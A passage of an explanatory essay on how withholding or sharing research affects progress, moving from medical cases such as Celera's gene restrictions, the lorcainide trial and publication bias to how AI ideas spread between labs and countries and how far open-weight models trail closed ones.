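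Some patients in Asia got artemisinin drugs without waiting for the WHO. The drugs reached Cambodia from China in the 1970s or soon after, Vietnam was making its own by the late 1980s, and Thailand introduced a combination in the early 1990s. In Cambodia, however, the drug spread faster than the knowledge of how to use it. People often bought artemisinin on its own and took too little, and some of the pills were fake or badly made. Maude and colleagues think these problems probably contributed to the artemisinin resistance later found there.

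### Isolated work that never surfaced

None of these people was completely cut off. Hanaoka learned from Dutch surgery and Chinese medicine, Long had trained in two major cities, and Project 523 used techniques such as X-ray diffraction that scientists elsewhere had developed. Their successes show that people with limited contact can make important discoveries, but not that a group could do so without any outside knowledge.

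They also don't show how often isolated researchers succeed, because we hear only about isolated work that later surfaced. Suppose 200 isolated researchers each try to find a new treatment, ten succeed, and five of those successes eventually become known. Historians would have the same five stories if only 20 researchers had tried and ten had succeeded. They couldn't tell from the stories whether the success rate was 5 per cent or 50 per cent, since failures leave few records.

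The same selection makes the delays look shorter than they are. Long's work became widely known because Morton's success prompted him to collect sworn statements from his patients and witnesses while they were still alive. Hanaoka had pupils who kept records. Someone with neither a rival nor pupils could have made the same discovery and died without anyone learning of it, and that delay would never appear in this comparison. Hua Tuo's anaesthetic is a partial exception, because historical texts mention it but nobody knows what was in it.

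Losing a discovery in this way does less harm if someone else soon makes it again. Long, Wells and Morton all found ways to prevent pain within five years of one another, and Long's rivals presumably knew nothing of his work. Because they were working on the same problem, his silence delayed the general use of ether by at most about four and a half years. Artemisinin might have taken longer to rediscover. Tu's group found it by searching thousands of traditional preparations, and there is no sign that anyone outside China was close to doing so.

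## What happens to medicine when results and materials are withheld?

Hanaoka and Long worked far from most of their colleagues. Medical researchers today mostly read the same journals and go to the same conferences, but companies and universities still sometimes withhold results, restrict their use, or never get round to publishing them. Economists have estimated how much harm some of these restrictions do by comparing restricted findings and materials with similar ones anyone could use.

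### Two years of restrictions on human genes

The publicly funded Human Genome Project began in 1990 and planned to sequence all human DNA by 2005. From 1996, its laboratories had to post new sequences on an open website within 24 hours. In 1998 a new company, Celera, said it would sequence the genome within three years, and the public project then moved its deadline from 2005 to 2003. Both published drafts in February 2001. Celera stopped there, while the public project continued and by 2003 had resequenced every gene in Celera's draft.

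In the meantime, Celera had sequenced about 1,700 genes, 6 per cent of the total, that the public project hadn't yet reached. Anyone could look at the data on Celera's website, and academics could use them for non-commercial research. But users couldn't pass the data on, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on them had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, even though everyone knew the data would be free within two years.

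Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared Celera's genes with genes that the public project sequenced in 2001:

| | Celera genes | Public genes |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per gene, 2001–09 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Genes with at least tentative evidence of a link to a trait or disease | 40% | 56% |
| Genes with strong evidence of a link | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Genes used in a diagnostic test by 2009 | 3.0% | 5.4% |

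These differences exaggerate the effect of the restrictions. The public project had targeted genes of known medical importance, such as the one linked to Huntington's disease, so Celera's genes were less promising on average. Williams adjusted for this using the number of papers published about each gene up to 2000. The adjustment reduced the gap in diagnostic tests from 2.4 to 1.4 percentage points, which is still about a quarter of the average rate. The gap in papers shrank more, from 0.88 to 0.33 per gene, or 15 per cent of the average.

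Williams also followed the same genes over time. Once a gene became free to use, scientists published about 0.11 more papers on it each year, a large increase given that the average gene got only 0.24. The increase lasted, so scientists hadn't just been saving up papers until the restrictions ended.

A third test used only Celera's genes. The public project resequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier research on a gene did not predict which year it would be. Scientists were soon publishing at similar rates on both groups, but the genes released in 2003 remained less likely to have a known link to a trait or disease. The results were consistent with a permanent loss of one year's research. Overall, Williams estimated that later research and product development fell by 20 to 30 per cent, although individual estimates varied more widely.

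These restrictions were mild, but they had a large effect, partly because firms had to tell Celera about their ideas for tests to get a licence. Celera could then have developed similar tests itself. Firms also tended to negotiate after they had paid for the research, when they were in a weak position to refuse Celera's terms. Academics were supposed to be free to use the data, but one scientist told Williams she wasn't sure she could share them with her own graduate students.

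Medicine as a whole may have lost less than these figures suggest, because scientists who avoided Celera's genes could have worked on other genes. Williams also didn't try to measure whether competition from Celera sped up the public project.

### Easier access to patented mice

The chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two kinds of genetically engineered mice. Cre-lox mice let researchers switch off a gene in chosen tissues, and Onco mice are prone to cancer. Researchers needed expensive licences to use the mice and had to report their progress to DuPont every year. In the late 1990s the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, reached agreements with DuPont that eased these terms for academics. According to the American Economic Association, they then filled out a one-page form and paid a small fee.

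*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared how citations to scientific papers linked to particular mice changed after the agreements, using mice that the agreements didn't cover as a control. Williams cites an earlier version, in which citations to papers on the affected mice rose by 20 to 40 per cent relative to the others.

According to lecture slides from the Collège de France, much of the increase came from scientists and institutions that had never cited the original paper, and from papers that used new keywords or appeared in journals new to that line of work. Both basic and applied research increased.

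In the TopCoder contest, by contrast, openness reduced variety, perhaps because contestants could copy the solutions that others shared. A lab mouse is a tool, and having one doesn't determine what a scientist studies with it. People are also less likely to try an expensive tool on a question that may not produce a useful result.

The journal version of *Of Mice and Academics* also found that scientists did not create fewer new engineered mice after the agreements. This is some evidence against the fear that openness discourages invention. But the agreements only made access easier for academics and left DuPont's patents in place, so the study can't show what would have happened if companies had also been able to use the mice freely.

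### Free access to papers

Journals also restrict access to findings by charging people to read them. In 2008 the NIH began requiring the researchers it funds to make their papers free online. Bryan and Ozcan (2021), in *The Impact of Open Access Mandates on Invention*, found that the requirement increased the share of funded papers that were free to read by 50 percentage points.

They then counted how often inventors cited these papers in the text of their patents. These citations are probably a better guide to what an inventor used than the references listed on a patent's front page. After 2008, inventors cited NIH-funded papers 12 to 27 per cent more often. If the whole increase came from the half of papers that had become free, citations to those papers rose by about 24 to 54 per cent.

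Citations by academics didn't change, presumably because most academics could already read the papers through their universities. A study of academics alone would therefore have found no benefit from free access.

The effect also appears outside medicine. From 2014 the US Department of Energy required its 17 national laboratories to publish their papers without a paywall. In *The Impact of Open Access Mandates on Scientific Research and Technological Development*, Probst, Lohmann and colleagues (2023) found that inventors used these papers 42 per cent more in patents. Neither study shows how many inventions depended on free access, because an inventor can cite a paper that only slightly improved the invention.

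### A trial that took 13 years to publish

Restrictions on genes, mice and papers slow research down. Missing trial results can also lead doctors to give patients the wrong treatment.

In 1980 British doctors tested a drug called lorcainide on people who had just had heart attacks. Irregular heartbeats often come before an early death from a heart attack, so cardiologists assumed that suppressing them would save lives. Lorcainide did suppress them, but nine of the 48 patients who took it died, compared with one of the 47 who took a placebo.

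The trial's senior author, John Hampton, explained in a 2015 article for the James Lind Library why the team wasn't worried. They had designed the trial to measure heart rhythms, not deaths. The overall death rate was about what they had expected, and the causes of death showed no pattern, so they assumed the difference in deaths was due to chance. If the drug had no effect on deaths, a split at least as uneven as nine to one would have happened about 1.5 per cent of the time, and doctors who run a lot of small trials will occasionally see such a split. Hampton's team could have judged their result better alongside results from other teams testing similar drugs, and those teams could have used theirs.

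Nobody set out to hide the result. Hampton's team sent it to *The Lancet* and then to two or three cardiology journals, all of which rejected it immediately. The manufacturer dropped the drug for commercial reasons, and the team moved on to other work. In 1993 somebody remembered the trial during a coffee break. Leading journals rejected it again, but the team got it published after adding "publication bias" to the title.

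Doctors widely prescribed other drugs of the same class during the 1980s. Large trials published in 1989 and 1992 showed that such drugs increased deaths. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review of similar cases, quotes a book's estimate that the drugs killed more Americans than combat did in wars such as Korea and Vietnam. This estimate covers the whole class of drugs, not just the deaths that publishing one missing trial might have prevented.

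Publishing the lorcainide trial earlier might have changed little. Chalmers (2015), in *The true lorcainide story*, pointed out that reviews from the late 1980s already showed that drugs of this kind were likely to be lethal, even without that trial. One review, in 1988, combined 14 trials and found that the odds of early death were about a third higher with the drug, although this could have been chance. A second review, in 1989, found a clearer increase. Doctors went on prescribing the drugs. Still, a warning in 1980 would have come eight years before the first of these reviews, and might have prompted somebody to run a large trial sooner.

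### How missing trials mislead doctors

Publication bias occurs when researchers or journals are more likely to publish some results, usually favourable ones, than others. *Reporting Bias in Drug Trials Submitted to the Food and Drug Administration* (Rising, Bacchetti and Bero, 2008) measured it by comparing published articles with the trials in companies' applications for new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2001 and 2002. According to *Bias, Spin, and Misreporting*, a commentary on the study, a quarter of the trials were unpublished, mostly ones with unfavourable results. The articles on the remaining trials left out a quarter of the main outcomes. When an article and the FDA's records disagreed, the article nearly always made the drug look better.

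Leaving out a quarter of the trials can make a drug look noticeably more effective than it is if the missing trials are the disappointing ones. Suppose a company runs twelve trials of a drug. In six of them, the drug helps ten more patients in every hundred than a placebo does, and in the other six it helps no more than the placebo. On average, it helps five more patients in every hundred. If three of the disappointing trials go unpublished, the average in the other nine is 6.7, so doctors will think the drug is a third more effective than it is.

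In Zollman's simulations, scientists who shared less missed favorable and unfavorable results alike. Publication bias removes mainly the unfavorable ones, so it misleads everyone in the same direction. Running more trials doesn't correct this error if the same proportion of unfavorable results goes unpublished. The FDA had seen the unpublished trials, so in this case it knew more than the doctors who prescribed the drugs.

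### Do researchers report their trials?

Registration makes unreported trials easier to spot. Researchers list each trial on a public website, ideally before it starts, and state what they plan to measure. Other people can then see if the results are never reported, or if the researchers quietly replaced a disappointing main outcome with a more favorable one.

A 2007 US law requires many trials to report their results on the website ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of their main completion date. Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) explains that this applies to good and bad results alike, whether or not the product goes on sale. But the law took years to have much force. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's online tracker, *Who’s sharing their clinical trial results?*, dates the law's effective start to trials due after January 2018.

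Many trials still don't comply. The FDA (2026) found that 29.6 per cent of the trials very likely to be covered by the law had no results on the website, though some of those results may be in journals. On 30 March the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for over 3,000 trials. It can also seek penalties of up to $10,000 a day, according to Citeline (2026). The most recent formal noncompliance letters went to Duchesnay and Addex in October, according to *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026).

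Even when results appear, they are often late. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined 6,763 studies linked to new drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that posting results took longer on average than the one-year limit. Companies seem to do better with studies they agree to run, or the FDA requires, as part of a drug's approval. RAPS's *Study* (2026) reports that companies completed these studies for nearly nine out of ten drugs that had them, and made the vast majority of the results public.

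In France, companies report trial results much more often than public institutions do. European law also requires results within a year, but Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) reports that only 21 per cent of French public-sector trials completed in 2021 had results in a registry within three years, compared with 69 per cent of private-sector trials. Public hospitals have no share price to protect, so most of their missing results can't be explained by commercial secrecy, which the FDA's commissioner accused companies of when the agency announced its reminders. The lorcainide story suggests more ordinary reasons, such as rejection by journals and researchers losing interest. A rule against secrecy would not solve those problems unless someone also had the time and money to write up old trials.

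### The coronavirus genome

The start of the Covid-19 pandemic shows how quickly researchers can use a finding when somebody shares it. On 11 January 2020 the virologist Edward Holmes posted the genome of the new coronavirus on a public website, on behalf of a team led by Zhang Yongzhen in Shanghai. Other Chinese laboratories had already sequenced the virus but had not published the results, and the authorities had restricted what laboratories could release. The day after the genome appeared, the authorities ordered Zhang's laboratory to close for "rectification".

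Vaccine makers could start from the published genome without waiting for a sample of the virus. An mRNA vaccine gives the body's cells genetic instructions for making one of the virus's proteins, so its designers mainly need the virus's genetic sequence. The American company Moderna and the NIH settled on a design on 13 January, two days after Holmes posted the genome. The first volunteer received the vaccine on 16 March. In December, regulators in Britain and the United States authorised a similar vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech.

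The sequence was so useful because researchers already knew what to do with it. Scientists studying MERS, a related disease, had found that two small changes to the spike protein on the virus's surface would keep the protein in the right shape for a vaccine. Moderna and BioNTech both used this technique. As Cohen and Levinthal argued, outside findings are most useful to people who have already done research of their own.

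Releasing the genome probably saved days or weeks rather than months. Thailand confirmed a case on 13 January, so laboratories outside China would soon have had samples to sequence. Most of the time between January and December went on trials and manufacturing, and getting the genome earlier would have done little to shorten those. But an outbreak can grow a lot in a week, and doctors also needed the genome to make reliable tests. Openness is harder to defend when a finding could help someone cause an outbreak, as with experiments that made bird flu spread more easily between mammals.

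### What patents pay for

Medicine also depends on exclusive rights. The large trials needed to find out whether a drug works are often a company's biggest expense in developing it, and other manufacturers can usually copy the molecule for much less. Without some protection from copying, the company would have little reason to run the trials, which is the problem Arrow described.

A patent usually gives a drug company exclusive rights for 20 years from the date it applies. In return, the company has to describe the invention publicly. Its rivals can't sell the same drug, but they can read how it works and look for a different one. A patent therefore restricts the use of an idea without hiding it from other researchers. This applies less to AI companies, which rely more on secrecy than drug companies do.

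The prospect of exclusive rights may even have made Celera's restrictions worthwhile. Williams notes that many observers credited the company with speeding up the public project. Celera's genes were 6 per cent of the total. If its restrictions reduced research on them by a quarter, the loss was about 1.5 per cent of research on all genes. Over the nine years from 2001 to 2009, that equals about seven weeks of research. If competition brought the whole genome forward by more than seven weeks, medicine may have gained overall. This estimate is rough because it treats all genes as equally important and assumes that research continued at a steady rate.

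Governments might have been able to get the faster sequencing without the restrictions. Williams suggests they could have paid Celera a lump sum to release its genes, an idea based on the economist Michael Kremer's proposal for buying out patents. The difficulty is knowing how much to pay. A company needs to expect a large enough reward before it invests, but by the time the government makes an offer, the company has already spent the money.

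The case for patents doesn't justify hiding trial results, because a company can publish them and keep its exclusive right to sell the drug. Publishing bad results can still hurt the company by lowering its share price and helping rivals avoid the same approaches. But if rivals don't find out, they may repeat the trial and give more patients a drug that the company already knows doesn't work.

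## How do AI ideas spread between institutions and countries?

A drug company has to describe its invention to get a patent, but an AI company can sell access to a model without explaining how it works. Some researchers think that secretive companies will progress more slowly. In November 2023, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said at a company event that "If you do [AI research] in secret, you fall behind", Verdict reported.

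Three years later, the most capable models on sale come from companies that keep their weights and much of their research secret. But these companies have always had access to other people's findings, and rivals that publish more are usually only a few months behind.

### The argument for exchange

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for work on neural networks. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, he gave three reasons for openness. First, other people look for faults in published ideas, whereas a weak idea can rise through a company's management without anyone checking it. Second, good scientists avoid employers who won't let them discuss their work. Third, the hardest problems need more ideas than any one group will have. LeCun thinks human-level AI is one of these problems and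 that "nobody has a monopoly on good ideas", so he dismissed claims that a team of ten could build it in secret within a few years.

He added that if somebody can solve a problem in secret, it probably wasn't very difficult. This claim is nearly impossible to disprove, because anyone who believes it can say that any problem solved in secret must have been easy.

In *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), the directors of HAI, an AI institute at Stanford University, point out that researchers openly shared backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, in the 1980s. University researchers, notably in Geoffrey Hinton's Toronto laboratory, then used free datasets to show what large networks could do with speech and images. Later researchers also had free software such as PyTorch. Now that companies publish less, the directors want universities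 to carry on open research.

LeCun and the Stanford directors have something to gain from openness. LeCun worked for a company that gave its models away, and the directors are asking for more support for universities. LeCun concedes that publishing is most useful for basic research. Work closer to a finished product depends on details of a company's own systems that wouldn't fit in a paper, and a company that wants to keep its lead won't publish them.

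By LeCun's reasoning, a closed lab that keeps reading other people's work should fall behind only if it fools itself or can't hire good people.

### From Montreal to Hangzhou and back

The history of language models shows how much developers have taken from each other:

| What spread | From | To | How it travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | University of Montreal, 2014 | Google, California, 2017 | Paper |
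| The transformer | Google, 2017 | OpenAI, San Francisco, 2018 | Paper |
| A way of marking word order | Zhuiyi Technology, Shenzhen, 2021 | Meta, Paris, 2023 | Paper and code |
| Experience of building Llama | Meta, Paris, 2023 | Mistral, Paris, 2023 | People changing jobs |
| Llama's design | Meta, Paris, 2023 | DeepSeek, Hangzhou, 2023–24 | Paper |
| A training method and a model's answers | DeepSeek, 2024–25 | Nvidia, California, 2025 | Paper and downloadable weights |

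Attention lets a neural network give more weight to the most relevant parts of a text. The Montreal researchers added it to an existing type of network for translation. Google's researchers then built the transformer, a network made almost entirely of attention, and nearly all large language models now use some version of it. LeCun recalls that the Google preprint had about 700 citations before it was presented at a conference.

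OpenAI used the transformer for its first language model, GPT-1, and released the code and weights. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) describes how OpenAI then became more closed. It released GPT-2 in stages, saying that people might misuse it, and never released the weights of GPT-3, which came out in 2020. Some observers noticed that the secrecy began around the time the models became commercially useful.

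Meta took about two years to produce OPT, a model of similar size to GPT-3. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture on the history of these models, dates OPT to May 2022. Meta also published its engineers' training logbook. A logbook can include some of the details that papers leave out, such as which problems came up during training and what the engineers tried. The British laser builders had needed visits and telephone calls to learn details like these.

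Meta's next model, Llama, came mostly from its Paris laboratory. Meta announced it on 24 February 2023 and shared the code and training details, but gave the weights only to approved researchers. Somebody leaked the weights a week later. In July Meta released Llama 2, which anyone could download. By then two of the original Llama researchers had left to co-found Mistral, which released its own model that September.

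DeepSeek, a company that grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, trained its first language model from scratch instead of using the leaked weights. The design largely follows Llama's, according to DeepSeek's paper. The company then published changes of its own, including a training method called GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores them, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. Suppose one of four answers to a maths problem is right and scores 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.25, so the model becomes more likely to produce answers like the right one, which is 0.75 above average, and less likely to produce answers like the wrong ones, which are 0.25 below. Earlier methods usually needed a second large network to estimate how good an answer was, which took more computing power.

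Nvidia, the American chip company, used this work in 2025 to make the model Llama-Nemotron Ultra. Its engineers modified a later version of Llama, trained it on answers written by DeepSeek's R1 model, and then improved it with GRPO. The model therefore drew on work from Paris, Hangzhou and California, and Nvidia needed no agreement with DeepSeek to make it.

This history supports the Stanford directors' claim that companies built modern AI on open research, but it can't show that AI would have stalled without that research. If Google had kept the transformer secret, somebody else might have invented it a few years later, just as three Americans separately found ways to prevent pain in surgery.

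### Who reads whom?

A history like this one also leaves out developers who borrowed little. Researchers have counted citations across millions of papers to see how widely ideas spread. AlShebli, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Beijing’s central role in global artificial intelligence research*, studied 2.2 million AI papers from 1990 to 2019. They compared 20 leading cities, calling those in Europe and the United States Western and the rest Eastern. When researchers in Beijing cited papers from the other cities, 55 per cent of those citations were to papers from Western cities.

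Western researchers cited Beijing's AI papers much less than would be expected from the number it produced. AlShebli and colleagues assumed that if people cited papers at random, a city that produced 5 per cent of the world's AI papers would get 5 per cent of every other city's citations. Beijing produced about 5 per cent of the papers in 2017 but got a smaller share of citations from every leading Western city. This may mean that Western researchers overlooked useful work, or that the average Beijing paper was less useful to them. Either way, Chinese researchers seem to have been reading Western research closely for years before DeepSeek. In a Brookings article, members of the team argued that even the United States needs knowledge from elsewhere, although they would prohibit collaboration on AI with military uses.

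People carry ideas too. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives the example of Microsoft Research Asia, which Bill Gates set up in 1998. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. KrASIA reports that American companies and institutions rely heavily on talent from China.

*China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, 2023) measures how moving between the two countries affects AI scientists' later collaborations. Among scientists who had moved from the United States to China, 54 per cent later worked with someone in the United States, compared with 3 per cent of similar scientists in China who hadn't made the move. Among those who had moved from China to the United States, 42 per cent later worked with someone in China, compared with 1.5 per cent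 of similar scientists who hadn't.

They also compared papers by mixed teams with papers published in the same year by teams of the same size whose lead scientists worked at the same institution. Chinese-led papers with American co-authors got more citations than those without throughout the period from 2000 to 2021. American-led papers with Chinese co-authors had this advantage only in the later years. Mixed teams also published a larger share of their papers at five top conferences where reviewers can't see the authors' names, so their advantage didn't come only from well-known authors attracting citations.

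AlShebli and colleagues also found the pattern when they compared papers with the same lead scientist, which addresses the possibility that better scientists have more foreign partners. But scientists may still save their most promising projects for partners abroad. The data also end before the recent boom in language models.

### Writing together and reading each other

*Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023) reports that Chinese authors wrote more than 70 per cent of China's AI papers without foreign colleagues, and fewer than 12 per cent with Americans. It concludes that learning from abroad played a secondary role in China's rise. But co-authorship figures leave out a lot of learning. DeepSeek, for example, copied most of Llama's design without writing a paper with anyone at Meta.

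Evidence is mixed on whether American and Chinese AI researchers are drifting apart. Jassem (2025), in *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry*, reports that they wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, more than any other pair of countries. But Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, find that the two countries moved apart between 2000 and 2021.

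Gallo and colleagues asked whether each pair of countries worked together more than their overall activity would predict. In 2021, for instance, French researchers wrote 198 AI papers with Italians and 52 with Tunisians. But Italy had 3,630 international collaborations and Tunisia had 352, so the tie with France was stronger for Tunisia, at about 15 per cent of its collaborations compared with 5 per cent of Italy's. American and Chinese researchers wrote more joint papers over time, but the number grew more slowly than their total research would predict. Citations between the two countries followed the same pattern.

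Ideas can also travel between the United States and China through other countries. Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and further from China, while Canada, France, Israel, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands moved closer to both. A Chinese method could reach an American lab directly or through a French or Japanese paper.

Open-weight models now connect researchers who never meet. The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026) describes WIRED magazine's count of more than 5,000 papers from the NeurIPS conference. About 3 per cent, or roughly 150, were collaborations between American and Chinese institutions. More than 100 papers from Chinese institutions made important use of Llama, and more than 60 with American authors used Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Counting only joint papers would therefore miss about half of the links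 between the two countries' researchers, and more if they also used other models from each other's country.

### How long does a lead last?

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. But it didn't publish the method, and it hid most of the model's reasoning from users. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model of similar ability, along with a paper describing its training method.

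DeepSeek knew from OpenAI's announcement that the approach worked and roughly what kind of training to use. One of Collins's physicists said that this sort of information made a laser much easier to build. DeepSeek may also have trained its system on answers from ChatGPT. Prospect's *The AI race shows no country can go it alone* (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive raised this possibility. DeepSeek denied any wrongdoing. Training one model on another's answers, known as distillation, lets a developer learn from a closed product without seeing its weights or reading a paper about it.

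In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag for other models. For each model, he took the day its weights became public and counted back to the first day people could use a closed model that scored at least as high on a general index of ability.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights released | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, United States | July 2024 | 71 |
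| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, China | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot, China | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon, United States | December 2026 | 175 |

The best open-weight model falls a day further behind closed models each day until a better open-weight model replaces it. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, but it was 93 days behind. It scored 337, while the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

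Other estimates of the gap are mostly a little longer. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found an average gap of four months since January 2026, up from three in its earlier estimate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months based on the length of the tasks models can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. For closed models, this length doubles about every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead means they can handle tasks about 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5), or 1.74, times as long.

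The lag is longer for some skills. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model at hacking and computer security was at least six months behind. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post that combines 17 tests, estimated the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can't train models on questions they haven't seen.

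Estimates of a single model's lag can vary greatly with the choice of tests. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, combined four tests and judged that in July 2024 Llama 3.1 had only just caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had released 16 months earlier. Raschka put the same model's lag at 71 days. His chart begins in May 2024, and 71 days before Llama 3.1's release is 13 May, so the chart may not go back far enough to show the full lag.

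### Have the closed labs fallen behind?

So far LeCun's prediction has been wrong about the leading companies, which became more secretive and stayed ahead. In May 2023 a Google employee warned in a leaked memo, also reported by Verdict, that open models were closing the gap "astonishingly quickly". Open models did get much closer, but they haven't overtaken the closed ones. According to Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, they are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep gaining new abilities.

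This is consistent with the broader claim that AI depends on exchange. The closed companies could read DeepSeek's papers and download its models, but DeepSeek couldn't do the same with theirs. In the example of four labs, a lab that reads everything and publishes nothing also ends up ahead. No one can tell whether OpenAI or Anthropic would have advanced faster by publishing more.

The short lags suggest that a secret method gives a company only a brief advantage, but they can't show why. Rivals may learn the method from the product or from former employees, or work it out themselves. The figures also compare only models the public can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case their real lead is longer.

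Open-weight developers also withhold information. Mozilla looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of its training data. Someone who downloads one of these models can use and modify it but would have trouble rebuilding it from scratch.

Some advantages may be harder to copy than a method. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Lambert suggested that closed labs could pull ahead by training their models directly on feedback from users. A rival can read how to do this but would need its own users to provide the feedback.

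### Plenty of papers, fewer chips

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China. Chinese developers have trouble getting equipment, but they can read almost anything that researchers elsewhere publish. American chemists faced nearly the opposite situation in the First World War.

DeepSeek said it used chips bought before the restrictions and weaker ones that Nvidia had designed for export to China. Anthropic's chief executive claimed that DeepSeek had also used smuggled chips. According to Prospect, DeepSeek claimed to have trained its model in two months for under $7 million, a tenth or less of what comparable systems had cost. That comparison is too favorable to DeepSeek, because its own paper says the figure excludes earlier research and experiments.

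DeepSeek found ways to save computing power. Its V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each word or part of a word. This mixture-of-experts design sends each piece of text to the few parts of the network best suited to it. Researchers at Google had applied the idea to large language models in 2017. DeepSeek improved the design partly because it had fewer good chips, and then published its improvements, so American labs with plenty of chips could use them too.

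Having more chips doesn't guarantee a better model. Amazon's Ergo was about three months behind Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, even though Amazon can buy the chips that Moonshot can't. The chip restrictions may still have slowed Chinese labs, which might otherwise have caught up with the closed American models or overtaken them. The restrictions were also incomplete, because Chinese companies could rent computing power from data centres in other countries.

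If a lack of chips forced a company to release new models less often, its average gap behind the best closed model would grow by only half the added time between releases. Suppose a company releases a model every six months, and each is two months behind at release. The gap grows to eight months just before the next release and averages five. With a release every twelve months, the gap would grow to fourteen months and average eight. This assumes that each model would still be only two months behind at release, which is optimistic for a company with less computing power. Smaller updates between major releases would reduce the gap.

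A shortage of chips can also make it harder to use other people's ideas. AI researchers usually find out whether a method works by training models with it, so a lab with few chips may read about ten promising methods but be able to test only two. Cohen and Levinthal called the ability to use outside ideas "absorptive capacity", and in AI, building it takes a lot of computing power.

Some American companies use Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, has used Alibaba's Qwen. Price is probably one reason. Björkegren cites two papers which found that open-weight models can cost 70 to 90 per cent less to use than closed ones of similar ability. If the US government banned Chinese models, American engineers could still read Chinese papers and use the methods in their own models.

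## Can a closed AI lab keep advancing on its own?

The leading AI companies have become more secretive and stayed ahead. They may hardly need outsiders' research any more, or they may still use a great deal of it. AI systems now do part of the research. If enough of them could replace an outside research community, a lab could keep advancing without publishing its own research or using outsiders'.

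### What AI companies still publish

For about a decade, big technology companies attracted academics partly by promising that they could keep publishing. That changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and the research became much more valuable commercially. By February 2024, according to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*, the top AI firms were asking employees to keep their achievements secret and sometimes to stop publishing papers.

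John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies scientific practice, and his colleagues have since examined how much AI start-ups publish. Their preprint, posted in July 2026, covers all 317 private AI companies worth more than $1 billion that existed between 1998 and 2025. They counted journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints with a company researcher as first or last author, which usually means the company contributed substantially. More than half of the companies had never produced one, according to a *Science* article reposted by Roughly Daily. The others had produced 2,077 in total. In 2025, the companies together accounted for about one in 1,000 AI papers.

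These figures don't show that half of the companies are hiding discoveries. Many of them may only build products on other people's models and have little research to publish. The count also left out blog posts and technical reports, where AI companies now announce much of their work. It covered only private companies, so we can learn little from it about Google or Meta.

OpenAI's papers received nearly 40 per cent of all the citations in the study, so its published work has been very influential. But only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more of the papers the study counted.

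Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, told *Science* that AI companies often gain little from disclosing technical advances. Google, for example, patented parts of the transformer, but Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, doubted that anyone was paying Google for it.

Developers who release their models for download have also become less open about how they made them. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Models whose developers had disclosed available training data made up 79.3 per cent of downloads in 2022 but only 39 per cent in 2025.

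Some of this fall is probably due to a change in what people download. Before late 2022, about three-quarters of downloads were of fairly small models that mostly classify or index text and images. People have since turned to much larger models that generate text, images and video, and their developers have more to lose by revealing their data. Whatever the cause, other researchers can learn less from the models they download. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) describes a study that found companies across the industry withholding key information.

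### Conference papers have become more open

Academic AI research, by contrast, has become more open. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to check 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. The proportion of experimental papers that shared their code and used public data rose from 11 per cent in 2014 to 64 per cent in 2024.

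They also estimated how many of these papers other people could reproduce. An earlier study had managed to reproduce 86 per cent of papers with both code and data, and 33 per cent of papers with data alone. In 2024, 64 per cent of papers had both and another 27 per cent had only data, so the estimate for that year is

0.64 × 86% + 0.27 × 33% ≈ 64%.

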